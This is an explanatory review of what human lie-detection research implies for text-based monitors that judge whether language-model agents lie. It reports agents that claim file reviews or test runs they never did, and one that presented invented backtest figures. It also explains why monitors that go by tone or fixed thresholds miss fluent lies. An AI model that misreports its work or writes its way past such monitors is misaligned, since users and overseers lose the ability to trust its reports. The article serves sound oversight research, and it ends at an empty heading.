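# What human lie-detection research implies for text-based honesty monitors of language models

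## What a text-based honesty monitor does and how it is scored

A text-based honesty monitor is a program that estimates how likely it is that a language model is lying, based on text the model wrote. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents, running commands, editing files and operating other software on a person's behalf, sometimes for hours, and then reporting what they did. The person usually reads the report and not the record of the work, so if the report is false, they may see no sign that anything went wrong.

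False reports are not rare. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible file-review jobs and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, and in 52.8% of those runs it still claimed a complete review. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, counted 679 cases of agents misdescribing their own actions, about a tenth of its sample. In one incident in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), an AI presented win rates and profit figures from backtests (trials of a trading strategy on past data) that it had never run.

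Psychologists and computational linguists have been trying to tell lies from truths in human statements for decades. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, found 289 reports from the past 25 years, covering 6,136 classification models. This literature could guide the monitoring of language models, because the task is similar and the models learned to write from human text, but it may also mislead. A human liar remembers what happened and usually has something to gain or lose, while a model that invents a test run may have no such memory or stake. Each finding about humans therefore needs separate evidence that it holds for models before anyone applies it to them.

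### From text to flag

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, run the test suite (a set of small programs that check whether the code still works) and report back. The agent changes the code, never runs the tests, and writes, "I ran the full test suite and everything passes." The monitor takes this message as input and returns a score that is higher the more the message looks like a lie. The operator chooses a threshold beforehand. If the score is at or above it, the monitor flags the message and someone investigates, perhaps by opening the log. Otherwise, the message goes through.

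There are two common ways to produce the score. According to Loconte and colleagues, researchers who study human deception usually collect statements labelled as truthful or deceptive, turn each into a list of numbers (counts of certain words, for example), and train a classifier, a program that learns from these examples how to label new statements. The other way is to ask a second language model to judge the first. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) showed the judge the whole conversation, including the reasoning the first model wrote before answering, and asked it to grade from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the first model was lying. They counted grades of 8 and above as lies, a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb and did not tune. They removed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, because the judge could otherwise have read the order to lie there.

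For the test-suite message, a judge of this kind might find "I haven't run the tests, but I'll say they pass" in the reasoning and return a 9. If it saw only the message, it would have very little evidence, since an agent that had run the tests could have written the same message.

So a good deal depends on what the monitor gets to see. The possible inputs are:

- The answer itself. It is always available, and it is the closest match to the statements that psychologists study.
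- The written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models produce before answering. The monitor in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) worked from this and the customer's question, without the final answer, and had to infer whether a customer-support model knew of a product defect and planned to deny it.
- Replies to further questions, such as "did you lie in the last message?". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that asking follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning they produce can improve the prediction of misbehaviour.
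- Internal activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces text. An activation probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, needs access to the inside of the model and so is not a text-based monitor.

### What counts as a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The traditional philosophical definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also requires the speaker to address another person and intend that person to believe the statement. Philosophers still dispute the intention requirement, and several of them reject it, according to *Lying and Deception*. Definitions also differ in work on language models. Cooney and colleagues define a lie by belief alone. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) include intention in their definition in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test that puts models under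 pressure to say false things. They don't check for intention in each case, but write scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. Belief is already hard to establish, so a definition that doesn't also require establishing intention has a real advantage.

Under either definition, whether a statement is true does not determine whether it is a lie. In a Jean-Paul Sartre story that the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement is true, but the prisoner has still lied. Someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken, not lying. Ren and colleagues therefore assess honesty and accuracy separately. They call a model dishonest when its statement differs from its belief, and inaccurate when its belief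 differs from the truth.

In the test suite example, if the agent opened yesterday's log and mistook it for today's, its report is false but honest. The execution record proves that no test ran today, but not that the agent knew this. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, where an agent reports "All tests passed" after a failure. They would call the report dishonest only with evidence of what the model judged when it wrote it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The false claims that Smyth and colleagues counted are likewise not necessarily lies, because their criterion compares the report with the record without considering the agent's state of mind.

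A true statement can also mislead. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. He has been ill, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. An agent would palter if it wrote "the test suite covers every function I changed" in the hope that the user would assume the tests ran. A perfect lie detector would not flag this, even though the user might mind. It would also not flag plain omissions. In 27.5% of the incomplete reviews in the Smyth study, the agent did not mention the gap, but it also did not claim to have read everything.

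Role-play is harder to classify. It helps to separate sincere language, which states what the speaker believes, from performed language, which a speaker produces to play a part or create an impression. Lies are performed, and so are an actor's lines and a novelist's dialogue, but actors and novelists expect their audience to know they are performing, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario in which it is a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a security breach. The model assured the President that all was well and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering expression. The benchmark would mark that reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the situation to be real.

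Researchers disagree about whether a false statement made in character counts as a lie. Xiao and colleagues exclude cases where the setting permits deception, such as a model that plays a werewolf in the party game Werewolf and claims to be a villager. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the model believes in its default role as an assistant, even if it fits the character, because the user sees the same false content either way. Neither rule closely matches what happens inside the model, since *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that taking on a persona only partly shifts a model's internal representation of truth. The same monitor outputs will get different error rates under the two rules. The rules mostly agree on an agent's report about its own work, because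 nobody has asked the agent to play a character.

### Sounding sincere and being honest

People detect lies poorly when they go by how sincere a speaker sounds, and a monitor that looks for insincere-sounding text would use the same approach. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that listeners judge honesty mainly from a speaker's overall demeanour, and that this misleads them about a sizable group of speakers, who either lie smoothly or tell the truth awkwardly. Different listeners tend to make the same mistake about the same speaker, so asking more listeners does not help much. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, therefore distinguish a speaker's credibility, which is the share of judges who believe them, from their detectability, which is the share who judge them correctly.

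Language models can also produce smooth lies. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When the researchers instructed a model to give a false answer, the first rating dropped much further than the second. Human readers then compared deceptive answers, and in 78% of comparisons they said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating. These ratings are the models' own reports and may not reflect any inner state, but the readers' preference holds either way.

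Conversely, an agent's honest report can sound evasive. An agent might write, "I think the tests passed, although the output was cut off and I may have misread it," and believe what it wrote. A monitor that responds to tone would flag this message and miss a confident fabrication.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 reports, 100 of which are lies. The base rate, the share of all statements that are lies, is then 10%. Invented but plausible results might look like this:

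| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest statements | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of lies that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%.

Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are right, which here is 80 plus 810, or 89%. A monitor that never flagged anything would get 90%. Loconte and colleagues estimate that the average published classifier of human statements also does worse than always guessing the larger class, reaching 83.6% when nine statements in ten belong to the same class.

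Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on lies (80%) and the accuracy on honest statements (90%). The monitor in the table gets 85%, and one that never flags gets 50%, which is chance. Because the two groups count equally, balanced accuracy does not change with the base rate of lies. It is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag, because the share of flagged statements that are lies (the positive predictive value) falls as lies become rarer.

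All of these numbers are measured at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor catch more lies but also flag more honest statements. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. For example, if two lies score 9 and 6 and two honest statements score 7 and 2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

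A detector can have a fair AUROC and still be useless at the threshold its operators chose. Cooney and colleagues tested an activation probe on models they had trained to hide certain behaviours. Its median AUROC was 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The probe's scores partly separated lies from honest statements, but most of that separation was lost at a threshold calibrated on ordinary text.

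### From a difference in wording to an accuracy

Psychologists often instead report how much a single feature of a statement differs between lies and truths. They express this as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread within each group). Hedges' *g* is *d* with a slight correction for small samples. If truthful accounts contain 30 details on average and lies contain 27.4, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, then *g* is 2.6 / 10 = 0.26.

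To turn this into an accuracy, assume that the feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups and that there are as many lies as truths. The best rule is then to cut halfway between the averages, at 28.7 details, and call everything below the cut a lie. Each average lies *g*/2 standard deviations from the cut, so the share of statements on the correct side is

accuracy = Φ(*g*/2),

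where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For *g* = 0.26 this is Φ(0.13), or 55.2%. Loconte and colleagues use the formula to convert exactly this value, which an earlier meta-analysis had found for single word-count cues. The same assumptions give an AUROC of Φ(*g*/√2), about 0.57.

The formula applies to one cue at a time. Several cues can be more accurate together if they carry different information. Ten unrelated cues of this size, optimally weighted, would reach about 66% accuracy. A single cue would need a *g* of about 1.05 to reach 70%, four times the difference in the example.

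## Verbal cues to lying in people and how strong they are

A verbal cue is a measurable feature of wording or content that may differ between lies and truths, such as the number of details in an account. A monitor given only a model's answer must rely almost entirely on such cues. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why lying should change what people say, and each predicts different cues.

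Software can count many verbal cues to lying. Researchers most often use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which looks up each word of a text in a dictionary sorted into categories, such as negations or words for anger, and reports the percentage of the text in each category. The 2001 version had 2,000 words in 72 categories. Its makers did not design it to detect lies, so researchers have to decide which categories they expect liars to use more or less than truth-tellers. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, explains the reasoning for most of those choices.

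### Why lying might change wording

Lying may take more mental effort than telling the truth. Someone describing a real event can mostly recall it, while a liar has to invent a plausible story, keep it consistent with whatever the listener may already know, and watch how the listener reacts. With less attention left for wording, liars should give shorter and simpler accounts. Software can measure this by counting words and calculating the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, so it is best compared between texts of similar length. LIWC also counts "exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without", which people use to draw distinctions.

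Liars may also distance themselves from what they say, because they feel guilty or have less invested in a claim they know to be false. If so, they should say "I" and "me" less often and refer more to other people. Guilt and fear might lead them to use more negative emotion words, and a defensive liar might use more negations, such as "no" and "never". Distancing should also make liars sound less certain, with more words like "maybe" and fewer like "always".

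Reality Monitoring is a theory of how people tell their memories of real events from things they have only imagined. Memories of real events carry more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while imagined events carry more traces of the thinking that produced them. Deception researchers extended the theory to other people's stories by treating a lie as an imagined event. Lies should then contain fewer words for sights, sounds, places and times, and more words about thinking. Hauch instead predicted fewer thinking words in lies, because people often explain how they know that something happened, for example that it must have been the day before Easter because Good Friday was their birthday. Since there is a theory to explain either result, a difference in thinking words is weak evidence about which theory is right.

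Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher based their verifiability approach on a dilemma for liars. Details make a story more convincing, but an investigator may check them. A liar should therefore prefer details that nobody can check, such as "I sat on a bench for a while", to checkable ones, such as "I paid by card at the station café". The cue is the number of checkable details, or their share of all details. Human coders usually count them, because a word list does not distinguish a card payment, which leaves a record, from sitting on a bench, which does not. Software could estimate the number from names, places and times in the text.

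Liars also control what information they give away. When researchers ask them about their strategies, they mention keeping the story simple and leaving out anything incriminating. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, studied three cues that draw partly on such strategies. Liars are expected to report fewer complications, which are events that make the story more complex, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at a different entrance. They are expected to report more common knowledge details, which anyone could supply without having been there, such as spending a couple of hours at a museum. They are also expected to use more self-handicapping strategies, which are excuses for not giving information, such as saying that a bungee jump was over too quickly to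 describe. Trained people code all three cues by hand.

### Counting the words in two statements

Suppose cash has gone missing from an office, and two employees describe their evening. One is telling the truth:

"I think I left around six, but I forgot my keys, so I went straight back. I heard Dana on the phone in the kitchen."

The other took the money:

"We left at five and went home. I never went near the cash box. They always blame us, and I hate it. Just ask Dana."

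Each statement has 25 words, so every word counts for 4%. A simplified version of the LIWC lists gives these results:

| Category | Truthful statement | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns (I, my, we, us) | 24% | 16% |
| Third-person pronouns (he, she, they) | 0% | 4% |
| Exclusive words (but, except) | 4% | 0% |
| Negations (no, never) | 0% | 4% |
| Anger (hate, kill) | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing (heard, listen) | 4% | 0% |
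| Certainty (always, never) | 0% | 8% |

Every row except the last differs in the predicted direction, but only because the statements were invented to show the cues. Most of the differences depend on a single word. If the honest employee had said "and I forgot my keys", the difference in exclusive words would disappear.

The count also makes errors that a human reader would notice. It counts "never" twice, as a negation and as a certainty word. It counts "around" as a space word, although "around six" is a time. The liar's "just ask Dana" invites a check, which the verifiability approach would treat as a sign of honesty, but no category in the table covers it.

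### How strong the cues are

In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues published *Cues to Deception*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of 158 verbal and nonverbal cues. Nearly three quarters of the cues had no reliable link to lying. The median cue differed between liars and truth-tellers by 0.10 standard deviations, so someone relying on it alone would classify 52% of statements correctly. Most of the studies used low-stakes lies told in a laboratory, so the figures may not hold for high-stakes lies.

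Weak cues also help explain why people are poor lie detectors. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 meta-analysis, Hartwig and Bond found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, but that the cues they use are too weakly related to lying to support accurate judgments. Making a monitor better at noticing cues may therefore not help much if the text contains only weak cues.

*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) is the largest synthesis of computer-coded cues, covering 79 cues from 44 studies. It is the journal version of the first meta-analysis in Hauch's dissertation. The table below gives the average differences by cue family, mostly after removing outlying studies. Positive numbers mean that a feature is more common in truths than in lies.

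| Prediction about liars | Reliable differences | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| More mental effort | Variety of content words 0.48; number of words 0.24; exclusive words 0.24; type-token ratio 0.14; number of sentences −0.33 (opposite to prediction) | Word length, verbs, causal words, writing errors |
| Less certainty | Tentative words 0.13 (opposite to prediction) | Certainty words, modal verbs |
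| More negative emotion | Anger −0.27; general negative emotion −0.18; negations −0.15 | Anxiety, sadness |
| More distance | All first-person pronouns 0.14; second-person −0.10; third-person −0.10 | First-person singular alone, passive voice, verb tense |
| Less detail | Hearing 0.17; quantifiers 0.14; sensory words 0.06; motion verbs −0.09 (opposite to prediction) | Seeing, feeling, time, space |
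| Fewer references to thinking | Insight words 0.13; cognitive processes 0.09 | |

The mental-effort theory has the most support. The variety of content words, the strongest cue in the table, would give an accuracy of only about 59% by itself, and its average comes from seven studies. The number of words would give about 55%. Reality Monitoring has little support, since words for time and place did not differ at all between lies and truths. Hauch suggests that word lists may be a poor way to measure what the theory describes, because a human coder can recognise a vivid scene that contains few words from the sensory list.

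Some of these averages are uncertain. The difference of 0.14 for first-person pronouns appears only when one extreme study is removed. With that study included, the difference drops to 0.05 and is no longer reliable. For anger words, Hauch and colleagues attribute about 93% of the variation between studies to real differences between them rather than to chance. Their averages come from a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all studies measure the same underlying difference. When results vary this much between studies, that assumption makes the published margins of error too small.

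The overall figure of 0.26, which the previous section converted to 55.2%, also overstates how strong the cues are. Hauch and colleagues collected 1,093 estimates, whose plain average was −0.01. They got 0.26 by ignoring the signs and averaging the sizes, which treats every result as if theory had predicted its direction. Chance differences therefore raise the average instead of canceling out. In a study with about 100 statements, the median here, half of them lies, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.16 in one direction or the other. A good part of the 0.26 may therefore be noise.

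Liars used slightly fewer tentative words than truth-tellers, and the two groups did not differ in certainty words. This matters for anyone building a monitor, because it is natural to read hedging as a sign of lying. DePaulo and colleagues had found that liars seemed more uncertain than truth-tellers, by 0.30, but that figure came from human observers, who could often also see or hear the speaker. Hauch's possible explanation for the gap is that liars may avoid admitting doubts or gaps in memory because they think this would make them less believable, whereas honest people have less reason to hide them. In DePaulo's 2003 data, truth-tellers did admit to forgetting things more often, by 0.42, though only five estimates support that figure.

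The size of a difference also depends on the circumstances. Liars used fewer words than truth-tellers when the event was negative (a difference of 0.54), but not when it was neutral. The difference in length was 0.33 in handwritten accounts and 0.26 in spoken ones, but only 0.10 in typed ones, perhaps because people who type can edit. It was 0.47 for unmotivated liars and only 0.18 for highly motivated ones, which fits the idea that people who care about being believed control their words better. But highly motivated liars also used more negative emotion words, so their control was incomplete. The effects of these circumstances are hard to separate, because studies that differ in one respect, such as typing, often differ in others, such as whether anyone was asking questions.

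Programs built specifically to detect deception did not do better than LIWC overall. Their results were stronger for one cue, "we" and similar pronouns, and weaker for four others.

### How many of the cues are real

In *Lessons from Pinocchio* (2019), Timothy Luke questioned whether these small average differences are dependable enough to be useful. Luke used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer draws many artificial studies from a population where the true effect is known. Only some of those studies are then treated as published, which shows how far the published average departs from the true effect. The simulations indicated that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power (a poor chance of detecting a real effect) can greatly inflate the apparent strength of a cue.

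Suppose researchers compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers on a cue with a true effect of 0.2. The observed difference must reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. Only about one study in eleven will find a significant difference, and those that find it in the right direction will overstate the effect at least threefold. If journals publish mainly significant results, the cue will look strong to readers. Even if the true effect is zero, one study in twenty will find a significant difference, so a cue that doesn't exist can also look strong in published research.

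More studies usually correct such errors, but many cues have only a handful of estimates. The 2003 meta-analysis found that liars talked for less time, with a difference of 0.35 based on four estimates. For response length, which is nearly the same thing, the difference was 0.03 based on 49 estimates.

Roughly 40 of the 158 cues were statistically significant, when about eight would be expected by chance if none were real. The excess could reflect real cues, selective publication, or both, so the count does not show how many cues are real. Luke concluded that the literature was not informative enough to determine whether any given cue was real or a false positive, which leaves open that some are real. Because selective publication can inflate effects, a developer who picks the cues with the largest published effects will tend to pick the most exaggerated ones.

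Hauch and colleagues looked for publication bias in their own data and found mixed signs. Larger studies tended to find slightly smaller effects, as publication bias would predict. But published and unpublished studies differed reliably on twelve cues, and the unpublished studies showed the stronger effect on seven of them. A simple pattern of null results going unpublished therefore does not fit the word-count studies well. However, seven of the 44 studies reported only their significant findings, and the team had to leave out more than 50 others, most of them because they did not report enough data.

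### The case for cues that people code by hand

Researchers who defend verbal cues can argue that word counts miss what a passage means, whereas human coders can judge meaning and find larger effects. Psychologists in several European countries assess testimony for courts using Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a list of 19 criteria that trained raters look for in a statement. Hauch reports that a meta-analysis of 18 studies of children's statements found medium to large effects for almost all of the criteria.

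The meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues also supports the newer cues. Across 14 studies, truth-tellers reported more complications, with differences of 0.51 to 0.62 depending on the part of the interview analyzed. They also gave more details overall (0.28 to 0.45). Liars reported more common knowledge details (0.40 to 0.46) and more self-handicapping strategies (0.37 to 0.50). A single cue as strong as complications would give an accuracy of 60% to 62%, which is better than any cue in the word-count table but still wrong for more than a third of statements.

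There is also a practical argument for looking at complications and common knowledge details rather than the total number of details. That total depends on how talkative a person is and on what they are describing, so no one can say how many details an honest account should contain. Including a cue to lying, such as common knowledge details, helps because someone who reports many complications and few common knowledge details is more likely to be honest than someone who merely talks a lot. An interviewer can also notice a complication while listening, but cannot count hundreds of details.

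Still, the evidence is narrow. All 14 studies used the same coding procedure, which Vrij and colleagues introduced in 2017. None of them used written statements, and every participant had an incentive. The results may therefore not carry over to typed text, even when people write it.

Neequaye (2025), in *Reproducibility in lie detection research*, asked whether outsiders could check this work. He reviewed 30 publications on complications and found that they defined the cue consistently. The published numbers suggested that the results might replicate, but the detailed coding instructions and anonymised raw data needed to test this were not publicly available. Without them, if another team finds nothing, the original researchers can dismiss the result by saying that the team coded the statements wrongly, and nobody can check. A developer who asked a language model to count complications in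 place of human coders would have the same problem, because there would be no public standard to compare the model's coding with.

### When a cue changes direction

A weak cue still helps somewhat if it always points the same way, but not every cue does. Taylor and colleagues found in 2011 that White British participants used first-person pronouns most when telling the truth, while North African participants used them most when lying. Counting pronouns also picks up less in Spanish, where speakers often omit them because the verb ending usually shows who is speaking. Forty of the 44 studies in the 2015 meta-analysis used English.

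The direction of a cue can also change within one language. Liars said "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers when describing a negative event (effect size 0.27), but more when describing a neutral one (0.25). Hauch suggests that someone lying about wrongdoing has a reason to say "we", to share the responsibility. Liars also said "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers in face-to-face conversation (0.34), but more when there was no interaction (0.22).

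Study design reversed the result for "I" and "me". Hauch and colleagues found that lies contained fewer of these words than truths when the same people told both (an effect size of 0.28), but more when different people told the lies and the truths (0.70). The average effects in published and unpublished studies also went in opposite directions.

These results nearly cancel out when averaged, which is why the table shows no reliable difference for the first-person singular. A classifier trained only on accounts of negative events could learn that few uses of "I" suggest a lie, and this rule would be about 55% accurate on such accounts. On accounts of neutral events, the same rule would be about 45% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

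## How accurately people and classifiers tell lies from truths in text

A single cue is weak and may even point the wrong way, but a person can weigh a whole statement, and a classifier can combine hundreds of features. People without training or aids still judge only about 54% of statements correctly when half are lies. Published classifiers average about 74% accuracy, mostly on statements much like the ones they were trained on.

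### People without help

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements of just under a minute, half of them lies. Average accuracy was 54%. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven exceeded 60%, and chance accounts for almost half of the variation between groups.

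The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. A monitor with the same results would have a true positive rate of 47% and a false positive rate of 39%. The imbalance comes from what psychologists call truth bias, the tendency to believe what we hear more often than we doubt it, whether or not it is true. In these studies, the judges believed about 56% of the statements.

The share of statements a group of judges believed was unrelated to the share it judged correctly. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more honest statements. The groups differed mainly in how readily they called a statement a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. Levine describes experiments in which warning people about possible deception reduced truth bias without eliminating it.

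Most of these studies used video with sound, but people seem to judge transcripts about as accurately. Bond and DePaulo found no reliable difference in accuracy between people who read transcripts, people who heard recordings and people who watched video with sound, although only a minority of the comparisons involved transcripts. People who watched silent video did worse than readers. Readers were somewhat less trusting than people who watched video with sound.

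### Why people do so badly

As the previous section mentioned, Hartwig and Bond blamed weak cues more than wrong ones. To separate the two explanations, they used the lens model, a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. The first step is to predict from people's behaviour who is lying. The second is to predict from the same behaviour whom the judges will suspect. In simplified form,

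accuracy ≈ *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ.

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. *R*ₑ measures how well behaviour predicts lying, *R*ₛ measures how well behaviour predicts the judgments, and *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* reports that the two sets matched very closely, whereas *G* would be low if people relied on the wrong cues.

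The same meta-analysis helps show why the wrong-cues explanation seemed plausible. People often say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact correlated only weakly (−0.15) with whom they suspected of lying, while an impression of incompetence correlated at 0.59. People's intuitive judgments follow better cues than the ones they name.

Weak cues only partly explain people's low accuracy, because the available cues would allow them to do better. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) covers 144 groups of speakers for whom researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues. The combined cues correlated 0.52 with lying on average, but that figure is too high because the researchers had fitted each formula to the same statements it then predicted. For new statements, Hartwig and Bond estimated a correlation of 0.42, which corresponds to an accuracy of 67.9%.

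Combining cues raised the average correlation only from 0.43, for the strongest single cue in each study, to 0.52, and formulas with more cues did not do reliably better. Lies in criminal investigations and other highly motivated lies were about as easy to predict as lies people told only because an experimenter asked them to. The 67.9% is not an estimate for text alone, because on average only 14% of the cues in a study came from writing, while 48% concerned the content of speech and most of the rest were visible or vocal.

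Comparing the formulas with human judges also somewhat favors the formulas. Researchers fit a formula to many statements from the same situation, knowing which ones are lies, whereas a judge usually sees a stranger once and gets no feedback. Part of the gap between the judges' 54% and the formulas' 68% therefore reflects information the judges never had. Another part may come from the difficulty of combining many weak and conflicting cues in one's head.

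### Judging by detail alone

If combining cues is the problem, people should do better when they ignore all but the best one. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, tested this in nine studies. In two of them, online participants read students' accounts of what they had just been doing on campus. Half of the students were lying to cover up the staged theft of an exam. Some participants rated how truthful each account was, using any cue they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, without knowing that the study was about lying.

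The detail ratings separated lies from truths with an AUROC of 0.72 in one study and 0.71 in the other, but the truthfulness ratings did not reliably separate them. When Verschuere and colleagues set the threshold on one study and applied it to the other, they classified 65% and 67% of the accounts correctly using the detail ratings, compared with 50% and 52% using the truthfulness ratings.

Those percentages come from averaging the ratings of many readers, so a single reader would probably do worse. Both studies used the same 64 accounts, so they showed that the threshold worked for new readers but not whether it would work for new accounts. Other studies in the series used new material. In one, four interviewers questioned 44 people, rated the detail of their answers from 0 to 10 on the spot, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They were right about 91% of the truth-tellers and 67%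 of the liars, or 79% overall.

Two further studies compared people who judged by detail alone with people who judged by four cues, including detail. Those who used detail alone were more accurate, at 59% against 54% in the first study and 66% against 59% in the second. This fits the idea that the people who used four cues combined them badly.

The rule works only if honest speakers can and will give details and liars don't make up enough of their own. Both conditions held here to an unusual degree. Verschuere and colleagues report the total number of details for only one study, in which trained coders counted an average of 38 in truthful transcripts and 26 in lies. That is a standardised difference of 0.96, at least twice the average that Vrij and colleagues found across interview studies. The liars had also been told to lie, and Verschuere and colleagues warn that people with more at stake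 might add details to seem credible.

Looking for detail can backfire when a liar sounds detailed enough. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, telling observers to look for detail cut the share who recognised the deceptive interviewee from 43% to 23%, though this result concerns a single liar.

*How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* describes the total number of details as apparently the most diagnostic verbal cue, but unsuitable for practical use, partly because someone has to transcribe the interview and count the details. Software that analyzes text avoids this work, but it still has no standard for how much detail to expect.

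### How a classifier learns

Building a classifier starts with collecting labelled statements, for instance by asking half of the participants to invent an alibi. The next section discusses how far to trust such labels.

The second step turns each statement into numbers. Researchers have several ways to do this:

- Word categories and text statistics, such as the percentage of negations or the average sentence length.
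- Term frequencies, which count how often each word or short phrase occurs. "I never went near the cash box" adds one to the count for "never" and one to the count for "cash box", and word order is otherwise lost.
- Embeddings, which are lists of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words.

The third step is training. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, every feature gets a weight. A toy version with two features might compute

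score = −0.2 + 0.15 × (% negations) − 0.10 × (% exclusive words).

In the missing-cash example from the previous section, the lie contained 4% negations and no exclusive words, which gives a score of 0.4. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts this to a 60% probability of a lie. The honest statement contained no negations and 4% exclusive words, so its score is −0.6 and its probability of being a lie is 35%. The weights behind these scores are invented. In practice, the program starts with arbitrary weights and gradually adjusts them until the labelled lies get high probabilities and the labelled truths get low ones.

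More complex classifiers use the same basic procedure. Researchers can fine-tune a language model such as BERT, which has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, by training it further on labelled statements. They can also ask a large language model, without fine-tuning it, whether a statement is a lie.

The last step is to test the classifier, and the result depends on which statements are used. A classifier tested on its training statements can score well by memorising them. A hold-out test avoids this by setting some statements aside before training. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Both methods still test on statements from the same source as the training data. If the liars in a dataset all wrote about the same invented holiday, a classifier could score well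 by recognising the holiday. Testing on a separate dataset is harder, and is closer to the conditions in which a monitor is used after deployment.

### Twenty-five years of classifiers

Classifiers are hard to meta-analyse because one report may test dozens of versions on the same statements. In their October 2026 review, Loconte and colleagues recorded every version, not only the best, then used a statistical model that accounts for similarities between results from the same report or dataset. Of the 289 reports they reviewed, 161 gave enough information for this step, covering 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets.

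The pooled accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths, was 74.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the average. Individual results varied far more, and differences in sample size explain almost none of that variation. The variances that Loconte and colleagues report imply that about 95% of true accuracies across similar reports and datasets lie between roughly 32% and 95%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a new classifier trained on a new dataset will be.

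The average also comes from a narrow range of lies. Fake reviews are the subject of 42% of the reports. Only 16% cover accounts of past events, which are closer to an agent's report on its own work, and 82% use English datasets. Loconte and colleagues left out lies told by language models, so the 74.4% is an estimate for human liars only.

Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. Testing was also often lenient. Researchers tested about 24% of the 6,136 classifiers in the review on a separate dataset, and most of the rest on held-out or cross-validated statements from the same dataset used for training.

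The classifiers' 74% accuracy is not directly comparable with people's 54%, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same kind of lie and the people had none. Combining human and classifier judgments does not necessarily improve accuracy. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made a fairly accurate classifier less accurate, and others in which people relied on the algorithm too much. An operator cannot assume that a human reviewer who sees only the same text will correct a classifier's mistakes.

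### What goes with higher accuracy

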